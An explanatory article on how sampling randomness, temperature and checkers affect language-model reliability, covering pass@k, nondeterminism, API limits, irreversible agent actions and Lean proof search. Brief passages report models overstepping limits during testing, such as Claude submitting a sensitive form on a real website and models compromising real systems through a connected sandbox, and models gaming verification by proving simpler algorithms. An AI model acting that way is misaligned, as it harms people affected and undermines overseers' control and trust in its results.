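# Sampling randomness in AI models and when a checker makes it safe

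## How sampling makes a model's output vary

Large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness. This step is called sampling. Because of this randomness, a model asked the same question twice can give a right answer and then a wrong one, or a harmless reply and then a harmful one. The people who run these models can decide how much randomness to allow, how many complete outputs (samples) to generate, and how to choose among them.

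Whether the variety helps or hurts depends largely on how outputs are checked before they reach a user or act on the world. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can generate a thousand attempts, discard the 999 that fail and keep the one that works, using only some extra computing time. If an agent sends emails as it writes them, nothing checks them first, so even one bad email in a thousand reaches its recipient.

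### From raw scores to a token

The model gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$ (a logit, in the literature), which can be any number. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each one by a number $T$, the temperature, raises $e$ to the result, and scales everything so that the total is 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with raw scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token gets 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. Other temperatures give other splits (rounded here to two places):

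| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how spread out the probabilities are but not the ranking of the tokens. The bottom token's probability changes most in proportion, growing about twelvefold between the first row and the last, while the top token loses less than half of its probability.

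The software then draws a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 to choose the token. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, a number from 0.67 to 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next position from the extended text, so an early choice can change everything after it.

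Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. People often call it temperature 0, because the top token's probability approaches 1 as $T$ shrinks toward 0. The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so software treats that setting as a special case. The best temperature depends on how many samples one draws, and temperature can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

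A small chance of error at each token can become a large one over a long text. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, such as a wrong digit or a false premise, from which the text never recovers. The chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without such an error is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. Over 100 tokens the risk is just under 10%, and over 10,000 it is close to certainty. To keep the risk to 1% over 1,000 tokens, the chance per token would have to be about one in 100,000.

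This calculation is a crude account of how texts go wrong. Real errors cluster at the hard steps, and a model that reasons at length before it answers can correct some of its own mistakes. But the arithmetic still explains why people trim the tail of the distribution. A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more, and thousands of absurd continuations, each with negligible probability, can together make up that 0.1%.

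The common ways to trim the distribution all set some probabilities to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1.

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

In the toy example at temperature 1, top-k with $k = 2$ removes the third token and leaves the others at 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ does the same, since the probabilities of the first two tokens add up to 0.91. At temperature 2 they add up to only 0.81, so top-p keeps all three tokens, while top-k still keeps two. Min-p with a fraction of 0.2 also adapts, dropping the third token at temperature 1, where the cutoff is 0.13, and keeping it at temperature 2, where the cutoff is 0.10.

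### Checkers, coverage and all-runs success

A checker, which most papers call a "verifier", is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an output, such as a proof-checking program, a set of software tests, a second model or a human reader. A checker can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). A sound checker never makes a false acceptance, though it may still reject right outputs. A program that checks every step of a formal proof is close to sound, at least for the statement as formalised. A set of software tests usually isn't close, because a wrong program can pass if it fails only on inputs that nobody tested.

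If the operator can sample again, a checker's false rejection only means drawing another sample. A false acceptance is much more serious because it ends the search with a wrong output.

Now let $p$ be the chance that one sample is correct on a given task, and draw $k$ samples independently. (These letters have nothing to do with the ones in top-k and top-p.) All $k$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

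$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

which papers write as pass@k. The chance that every one of them is correct is

$$\text{all-runs success} = p^k,$$

written pass^k. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the two come apart quickly. With three attempts, the chance that all of them fail is $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, one in 8,000. The chance that all of them succeed is 85.7%, so about one time in seven something goes wrong.

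The same model with the same 95% success rate can be more or less reliable in use, depending on whether its output is checked. A sound checker that recognises a correct sample gives the user the benefit of coverage, since only one sample has to be correct. If the model handles three customers in a row with nobody checking, the relevant measure is all-runs success, because every run has to be correct.

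The earlier calculation that gave a 63% chance of at least one bad turn also applies to coverage. If a single sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a correct proof, then 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of containing at least one correct proof. Repeated sampling makes rare outputs likely to appear, whether good or bad, and a checker before release lets the operator keep the good ones and discard the others.

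Both formulas hold for one task with a fixed $p$, but they give misleading results when $p$ is an average over many tasks. If a model always solves 95 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other five, its average is 0.95, and its coverage and all-runs success both stay at 95% for any number of samples. Most real models fall somewhere between this case and one in which every task has the same odds, so using the average in the formulas tends to overstate coverage and understate all-runs success.

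Fully deterministic decoding is an extreme version of that example. On each task, $p$ is either 0 or 1, and extra samples don't help because they are all identical.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier findings of variation at temperature 0 in raw text, in the answers that software extracts from the text, and in generated code. The paper also lists practices that rely on outputs staying the same, including benchmark evaluations, regression tests (which compare a system's new outputs with its old ones) and set-ups in which one model grades another.

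Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's raw scores come from many long sums, and the order of addition can change the result of each one.

The order of additions can change from one run to the next. A common explanation is that parallel threads on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models may finish in a different order each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this incomplete and favors the explanation that He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in September 2025. On their account, the individual GPU routines, or kernels, can give the same result every time for inputs of the same shape. But a server processes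 many users' requests together in a batch whose size changes with traffic, and the kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The result for one request therefore depends on which other requests arrive alongside it.

The differences are tiny, often in the last bit of a score. They matter when the top two tokens are almost tied, because the last bit can then change which one ranks first. Once the two runs differ by one token, they are continuing different texts and can become arbitrarily different.

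Fixing the seed, the starting value of the pseudorandom generator, does not remove this variation. *The Token Not Taken* explains that a seed controls the sampling draws, whereas this variation comes from the numerical computation and the way the server groups requests. The variation also persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which may affect performance at temperatures above zero too. The paper also warns that an attacker might be able to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load from the variation.

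Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then gave outputs identical to the last bit. The new kernels added an overhead of about 61.5%, which the team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced to about 34%.

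*LLM-42* (2026) objects that this slows down everyone on the server, including users who don't need determinism. It measured a batch of eleven requests running at 931 tokens per second with the ordinary kernels. When just one of the eleven required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415. The paper instead proposes generating text the fast way, then verifying the tokens only for requests that need determinism and rolling back wherever verification fails. The overhead then grows roughly with the share of traffic that requires determinism.

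Making a model deterministic may well be worthwhile for an audit, or for a test that has to tell a real change in a system from noise. It doesn't make the answers more accurate, since a deterministic model that gets a question wrong will get it wrong every time. Customers who rent a model over the internet can't make it deterministic themselves, because they don't control the kernels or the batches.

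### What developers can still set

Developers' programs send requests to commercial models through an interface called an API. For years, developers could usually set temperature and top-p with each request, and often top-k as well, but they lost much of that control in 2026.

Anthropic has gone furthest in restricting these parameters. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.8, launched in May 2026, returns an error if a request sets any of the three sampling parameters to a non-default value, as Opus 4.7 has done since its launch on April 16. Claude Sonnet 5 followed in June, and in August the company dropped the parameters from its Python library. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* now lists them as removed for every model in the API version of October 21, 2026. Under earlier API versions, a custom temperature still works on models older than 4.7, which as of early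 December are Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 retires on January 22, 2027. If a request to Sonnet 4.6 changes the sampling settings, the text might not carry the watermark Anthropic uses to mark it as AI-generated. Anthropic advises leaving the parameters out and steering the model through the prompt.

A developer who reaches Claude through an intermediary may not see the error. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, ignores the three parameters for Claude Opus 4.7. Code that sets temperature to 0 will run there without an error, but the setting will have no effect.

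Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 because the model's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". Lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The guide tells developers to delete the parameter from old code, including code that sets it low to get deterministic outputs. Many developers had routinely set a low temperature on earlier models because it seemed the careful choice.

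Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* now lists temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated and tells developers to remove them. It also says that Gemini 3 and later models do not support `candidate_count`, the parameter developers used to get several samples from one request. Developers must now send a separate request for each sample.

OpenAI's restrictions depend on the model and on its reasoning effort, the setting for how much it reasons before it answers. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an API error showing that GPT-5 nano rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1. According to a forum member's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models in the GPT-5 series mostly take no sampling parameters, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its effort is "none".

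That exception applies to only some of the newer models. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support an effort of "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the GPT-5 rule still holds, the latter two accept no custom temperature. This is an inference from the forum's table, and a single test request would show whether it is true for any given model.

The three companies offer reasoning effort in place of temperature. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as the control for thinking depth, latency and cost, and developers cannot switch thinking off on that model. Unlike temperature, effort sets how much work the model does for each sample, not how much the samples differ from one another.

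Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can still set the temperature and use all the trimming methods. When the provider of a hosted model blocks or discourages custom temperatures, users are left to choose the number of attempts, the rule for selecting among them, and the reasoning effort for each.

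## Deciding whether an outcome can be checked in time

How many attempts to draw, and how to select among them, depends on what happens between the model finishing an output and that output taking effect. An output takes effect when it reaches a user or acts on the world, and that moment is its release. Five questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Is there a checker at all?
2. How often does it accept wrong outputs?
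3. Does it cover everything that matters, or only the task itself?
4. Does it run before release?
5. Can a failed attempt do harm while the model is still making it, or does the attempt stay in a draft or a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment)?

Even a sound checker limits the harm from a failure to wasted computing only if it runs before the output is released, because after release it can only record the damage.

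### Why checking can be easier than producing

Few kinds of work come with a checker. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) and numerical problems with an answer key. For other work, drawing more samples makes it more likely that one is right, but the operator can't tell which.

A checker is useful mainly because checking an answer often takes much less work than producing one. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle can mean trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

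If a fraction $p$ of samples is right, and the checker passes every right sample and no wrong one, it takes $1/p$ samples on average to get one that passes. Even if generating samples takes no work, this saves work only when $1/p$ checks take less work than doing the task once. If one sample in ten is right, a check has to take less than a tenth of the work of doing the task.

Adding two 900-digit numbers, another of Wei's examples, fails this condition at any success rate, because checking the sum by hand takes as much work as computing it. Checking every fact in an essay can even take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

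Once somebody has written an answer key or a good set of tests, every later sample is quick to check. Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this the "verifier's law". The essay lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution takes seconds to check, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks true quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. The first four matter just as much to someone sampling from a finished model, but ranking matters only when the operator has to choose among several acceptable outputs.

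Sudoku is a favorable example because its solutions are easy to check. Other outcomes are harder to check than to produce. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. This is less of a problem for sampling because a checker can reject any program it can't decide on. A checker that accepts only programs that have no recursion and whose loops all run a fixed number of times will never pass a program that runs forever. It will also reject many good programs, but a false rejection only means drawing another sample.

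*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) raises a more serious objection, arguing that checking a coding agent's solution is becoming harder than producing it. Agents now produce complex solutions easily, but it is hard to establish that a solution does what the user meant. Users often can't say what they meant until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Tests are easy to run but check only a small part of the user's intention. Expert reviewers can judge much more of it, but they can't keep up with the volume. Some of the tests the team collected from real projects had nothing to do with the task described, and others could be passed only by reproducing a typing error.

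Formal methods have the same difficulty. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for writing formal specifications, argues that the new bottleneck for programs that come with proofs is translating an informal intention into the right specification.

This objection narrows Wei's claim more than it refutes it. Checking a solution against a fixed specification is often still easy. The hard part is agreeing on what a good solution is, which Wei's first property already requires. Anyone relying on a checker should therefore find out who wrote the specification and what they left out.

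### How each answer changes the decision

A checker that accepts some wrong outputs limits accuracy, and more sampling can't raise that limit. Suppose one sample in ten is right, and a test passes every right sample and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, 100 right and 45 wrong ones pass, so 31% of those that pass are wrong. The share is the same with 10,000 samples.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, contrast proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof, with unit tests (small automatic tests of parts of a program), which sometimes accept wrong code. They found that the best number of samples can be zero if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. In the example above, using the test does more harm than good on average once the harm from a wrong answer exceeds about 2.2 times the benefit of a right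 one.

Even a checker that makes no mistakes about the properties it tests may not test everything the user cares about. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified code, found cases where models proved simpler versions of the requested algorithms. One example is union-find, which tracks which items belong to the same group, written without a shortcut called path compression. This version groups items correctly and passes verification, but it can be much slower.

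Whether a reply can be checked in time depends on the software around the model as well as on the checker. Many chat programs display a reply while the model is still writing it, so users see part of it before the whole reply can be checked. Holding the reply until it is complete makes users wait but leaves time for a check.

Finally, an attempt can do harm before there is a result to check. A failed proof is only text, but an agent working on live systems acts on them at every step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Drawing more attempts then makes harm more likely, just as it makes a rare correct proof more likely. A sandbox prevents this only if it is sealed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes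 one failure to a misunderstanding that left a test environment connected to the internet.

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls, which are a model's requests to run a program or use an outside service. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, which would put most agents below that risk and a few far above it. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

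### Seven cases

| Case | Checker | Accepts wrong outputs? | What it leaves out | Before release? | Can an attempt do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof-checking program | Almost never | Whether the formal statement is the intended one | Yes | No |
| Code patch with tests | Test suite | Sometimes | Security, and anything else without a test | Yes, if the tests run before deployment | Only if the code runs outside a sandbox |
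| Sum with a known answer | Answer key | Almost never | The working behind the answer | Yes | No |
| Medical advice | Expert review, if there is any | Sometimes | The effect on the patient | Review can; the effect shows later | Not while it is a draft |
| Drafted email | The person who will send it | Sometimes | Facts that person doesn't know | Yes | No |
| Email sent by an agent | Someone who reads it later | Sometimes | Facts that reader doesn't know | No | Yes, because the attempt is the email |
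| Database deletion | Comparison with a list of the intended records | Almost never | Whether anyone still needed those records | Not by default | Yes |

The same person could judge the same email equally well before or after an agent sends it. A mistake found in the draft takes a minute to fix, but once the agent has sent the email, the recipient has the mistake too.

An operator who already has the answer to a sum has little reason to ask a model for it. Having the answer beforehand matters mostly in training and testing, where people want to find out whether the model can reach it.

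Medical advice is harder to classify. A doctor can review it before the patient reads it, but can only predict its effect, which nobody can observe yet. The review is an imperfect check, but it is worth having because without it, the patient is the first to find out that the advice was wrong.

### Code that passes its tests but opens a security hole

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much functional tests leave out. They built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and told the agents only what the software should do. Hidden functional tests checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests replayed an attack against the running program. Six leading agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best of them at security, passed both kinds of test on only 25.1%.

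In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to rewrite the part of a Java program that imports data archives in YAML, a text format. It wrote 207 lines, compiled them and ran 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the default YAML reader, which lets an uploaded file specify the kinds of object the program creates and can let an attacker run code. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted reader and passed all the tests.

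Four of the five questions have good answers here. There is a checker, it is reasonably accurate about whether the code works, it runs before release, and the attempts stay in a sealed container. The only problem is that the functional tests don't check for the vulnerability, so it gets through.

Sampling until the functional tests pass would not make the code secure. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the functional tests on 89.1% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Pooling solutions from all six models gives secure code for more tasks, 198 of the 450 (44%), but an operator would need a security check to identify it. None of the models produced a secure solution for the other 252 tasks.

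When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its functional score barely changed. Nearly half of its working solutions were still vulnerable. The added sentence did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unwritten policy, such as which data a program may reveal.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet, whose solutions worked on 57% of tasks and were secure on 11.8%. Both benchmarks use features that human programmers once implemented insecurely, so the rates for ordinary code are probably better. However, *Intent Formalization* (2026) warns that developers now accept generated code with little or no review, so flaws that a human reviewer might catch may go unnoticed.

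Functional tests are therefore not enough for code that handles passwords, money or files from strangers. Before deploying such code, the operator should add security tests or an expert review, however many functional tests it has passed.

### An action whose perfect check comes too late

Suppose an agent removing duplicate customer records from a database deletes 400 records it should have kept. A query can then identify all 400 by comparing what remains with a list of what should remain, but the records can't be recovered without a backup.

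Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating one can be exactly undone by deleting it. Other actions can only be compensated for, as when a person cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee. Deleting unique data without a backup is irreversible. They point out that a more capable model can't reduce what it takes to undo an action it has already taken. Changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps does help.

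A backup is the obvious change, but it doesn't always restore what was lost. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Restoring an earlier state can also destroy other people's work. In experiments, putting back a saved copy of a file erased edits made after the agent's. Dropping a table the agent had created could delete a row added since, even though the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted.

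The two papers classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as something the sender can compensate for with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put a message meant for outsiders in their least reversible class, even when the sender can delete the stored copy. The stricter classification is better for deciding how to sample, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't take back a confidential salary list.

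People can easily overestimate what they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings of how easily the actions of 536 agent tools can be undone. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, while 67 marked the tool's actions as harder to undo. The differences show how much these ratings depend on judgment, but not which set is right, because Sufi was the only reviewer and often approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

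A better remedy is to delay release until the check has run. The agent can list the records it plans to delete, and a person or program can compare that list with the intended one before any are deleted. Many databases also support transactions, in which a program makes provisional changes, inspects the result, and then commits or cancels them all. Similarly, an agent can save an email as a draft so that it can be checked before it is sent.

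Some agent systems already work this way. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, STRATUS, that saves a checkpoint for each bounded set of actions and commits or reverts those actions according to a severity score. *POLAR*'s own method works out the recovery steps in advance so that a reviewer can inspect them before approving the action. But the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and methods for undoing effects on the outside world were even rarer.

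### Which way to sample

Before choosing a way of sampling, the operator should try two repairs. If the check runs too late, move it before release. If attempts can do harm, confine them to a sandbox or a draft. Where either repair is impossible, go straight to the last line below. Otherwise, a case belongs to the first line it fits:

- **The checker is sound and covers everything that matters.** Draw many varied samples and keep one that passes. Formal proofs belong here once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, and so do sums with an answer key.
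- **The checker gives a pass or fail but accepts some wrong outputs, or leaves out something important.** Draw a few samples, set the limit by the cost of a false acceptance, and add a separate check for whatever is missing. This is the place for code with tests, and for emails and medical advice that a person reviews first.
- **There is only a score.** Choose among a limited number of samples, because selecting too hard on the score can favor outputs that exploit its flaws.
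- **There is no checker, but separate answers can agree.** Draw several and take a majority vote. This suits a number or a multiple-choice answer far better than an essay.
- **None of these applies.** Judge the system by how often a single run goes wrong, and release its output unchecked only if that rate is acceptable. An agent that sends its own email is in this position, and so is one that deletes records nobody can restore. If the rate is too high, a person should take the final step.

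## Sampling widely when the checker is sound

A sound checker rejects a wrong proof whether the model wrote it at temperature 0 or temperature 2. As long as the attempts stay in a sandbox, the only harm more randomness can do is waste computing. Randomness changes how often a sample is right, and therefore how many samples the operator has to pay for.

### How many samples to draw

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 samples on average, drawing 1,000 samples will often not be enough, as the first section showed. With 3,000 samples, the chance of at least one solution is

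$$1-0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

For any small success rate $p$, the operator needs roughly $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of at least one success and $4.6/p$ for a 99% chance. If one sample in 1,000 succeeds, a 99% chance takes about 4,600 samples.

The search usually costs less than this because it can stop at the first sample that passes. With a limit of 3,000 samples, it draws about 950 on average. If generating and checking each sample costs two cents, the average cost is 19 dollars and the maximum is 60 dollars.

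In practice, nobody knows $p$ in advance. If 3,000 samples all fail, that is good evidence that the success rate is below one in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The failures aren't evidence that the problem has no solution, since the model may be bad at finding one.

### Choosing temperature and sample count together

The best temperature for one sample can be a poor choice for fifty. Take two problems. At a low temperature, the model solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. At a high temperature, it solves the easier one only 60% of the time, but it solves the harder one 5% of the time. The average coverage over the two problems is then:

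| Samples per problem | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% |
| 50 | 50% | 96% |

The low temperature gives better results with one or two samples but worse results with three or more. After a few samples, the model is nearly certain to have solved the easier problem at either temperature, so the difference depends on whether it ever solves the harder one.

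An operator who can change the temperature between samples can get most of the benefit of both settings. Drawing the first sample at the low temperature and the other 49 at the high one solves 45% of problems on the first attempt and still solves 96% within all 50.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They found that for one version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred.

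The same paper gives a way to measure coverage for many sample counts from a single batch. If $C$ of $N$ samples pass, then the estimated coverage for $k$ samples is the chance that $k$ of them, picked at random, include at least one that passed:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If one of ten samples succeeds, for example, the estimated chance of at least one success in five samples is 50%. An operator with a set of practice problems can draw one batch at each of several temperatures and use the estimates to find the best temperature for any number of samples.

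Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, propose a method for operators who have problems but no answers to them. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

In the three-token example from the first section, the entropy is 0.44 at temperature 0.5 and 0.83 at temperature 1. In real models, the average entropy rises slowly with temperature at first, then sharply. To test whether the higher temperature itself caused the jump, Du and colleagues raised the temperature while making the model follow the text it would have written under greedy decoding. The entropy stayed low. They concluded that the jump happens because the text deteriorates, with one bad token making another more likely.

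The TURN method generates samples at temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and averages the entropy at each. It then plots the logarithm of the average entropy against temperature and picks the temperature where the curve starts to bend upward. If a single correct sample is enough, it adds 0.1 to that temperature, because a few more bad samples do no harm.

Du and colleagues tested TURN on 13 small open models with 100 programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 samples passed its tests. For 11 of the models, TURN chose a temperature in the range that came within two percentage points of the best result. On average, its solve rate was about 0.6 points below that of the best temperature for each model. A fixed temperature of 0.9 lost only 0.9 points, while one of 0.1 lost 22.5. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding low temperatures when drawing many samples, and TURN adds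 a few tenths of a point. In a separate trial on mathematics problems, 40 samples were enough for a good estimate, so the method needs little compute.

The best temperature also depended on training. Models trained specifically for a task did best at about 0.9 to 1.1, and general-purpose ones at about 0.5 to 0.7, perhaps because a specialised model's unlikely choices are more often sensible.

Newer Claude models don't accept a custom temperature. An operator using one of them can still vary the prompt, for example by asking for a proof by induction in some samples and a proof by contradiction in others, or can divide the samples among several models. Like raising the temperature, these methods are meant to produce attempts that fail for different reasons.

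### How coverage grows with more samples

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, was 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% (126 of 128) with 10,000. The accuracy of a majority vote barely improved with the extra samples. The model is weak by current standards, but the way coverage grew with the number of samples is still useful for planning.

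These figures count a problem as solved if any sample gave the right final answer, so they include lucky guesses. In Pythia, a family of very small models, one with only 160 million parameters reached 57% coverage on MATH with 10,000 samples, but none solved any problem from a set of programming contests. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code. Lucky guesses may also help explain the difference, because a number is much easier to guess than a working program.

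On most tasks, the formula $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$ fit coverage $c$ after $k$ samples well, where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. Once coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems therefore shrinks as a power of $k$. In the MATH results, taking a hundred times as many samples cut the number of unsolved problems to about one eleventh. The formula fit poorly for the same model on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of problems for the proof assistant Lean.

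A power law is surprising here because the chance of failing all $k$ attempts at a single problem, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) traces the power law to differences in difficulty between problems. Each problem follows its own exponential curve, but a benchmark contains many problems with tiny success rates, so the average failure rate falls much more slowly.

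An idealised benchmark shows how this works. Suppose its problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after $k$ samples is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 9% after ten samples. For a single problem with the average success rate of 0.5, the chance of ten failures is only one in 1,024. The easy problems drop out almost at once, and those that remain are mostly very hard.

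Whether to continue a failed search depends partly on how many samples it has already used. On the idealised benchmark, a problem still unsolved after 1,000 samples has about an even chance of being solved in the next 1,000, but one still unsolved after 10,000 needs another 10,000 for the same chance. On MATH, each doubling between 100 and 10,000 samples solved only roughly 30% of the remaining problems.

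More recently, Bay and Yearick showed that as samples increase, coverage approaches but never exceeds the share of problems the model can solve at all. They also found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem once they accounted for its difficulty, so coverage grows slowly because some problems are hard, not because the model repeats itself. If a search has stalled, a stronger model or a different approach may help more than drawing more samples the same way.

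A weaker model sometimes makes better use of the same amount of computing, though. Brown and colleagues got higher coverage from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 than from the 70-billion one on MATH and the Lean problems, but the larger model was almost always better on the programming contests. The small model's advantage depends on a reliable check that takes little computing, since most of its samples are wrong.

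### Searching for a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Instead of writing out a whole proof and then submitting it, a model can build one step by step and have Lean test each step. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, works this way. According to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, a search goes as follows:

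1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, leaving the proof blank.
2. Lean displays the current state of the proof, meaning what it may assume and which goals remain.
3. A neural network reads the state, samples several possible next steps, called tactics, and estimates how many steps are left.
4. Lean runs each tactic. The system discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.
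5. The search moves to a promising state and repeats the process, balancing states that look close to a proof against those it has hardly explored. At states it often revisits, it samples more tactics.
6. If a tactic splits a goal into several smaller ones, the search has to prove all of them, and it favors the one that looks hardest.
7. When no goals remain, the standard Lean program checks the complete file again. A further command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

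For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes "P and Q", and another splits the goal into proving Q and proving P. Both of these goals follow directly from the assumption.

Checking each step can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model picks the right one a tenth of the time. A complete proof written in one go then succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If a checker could identify the right step each time, the model would need about ten tries per step, or 200 for the whole proof. Lean, however, can only check that a tactic is valid, not that it leads toward a proof, so a search can keep taking valid but useless steps indefinitely. AlphaProof therefore needs the network's estimate of the remaining distance. A bad estimate wastes time, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof.

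AlphaProof also used Lean to rule out wrong answers. Some problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, asked for an answer as well as a proof. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to a third. Lean checks disproofs as strictly as proofs, so this step never eliminated a correct answer. AlphaProof then solved all three problems, taking two to three days on each.

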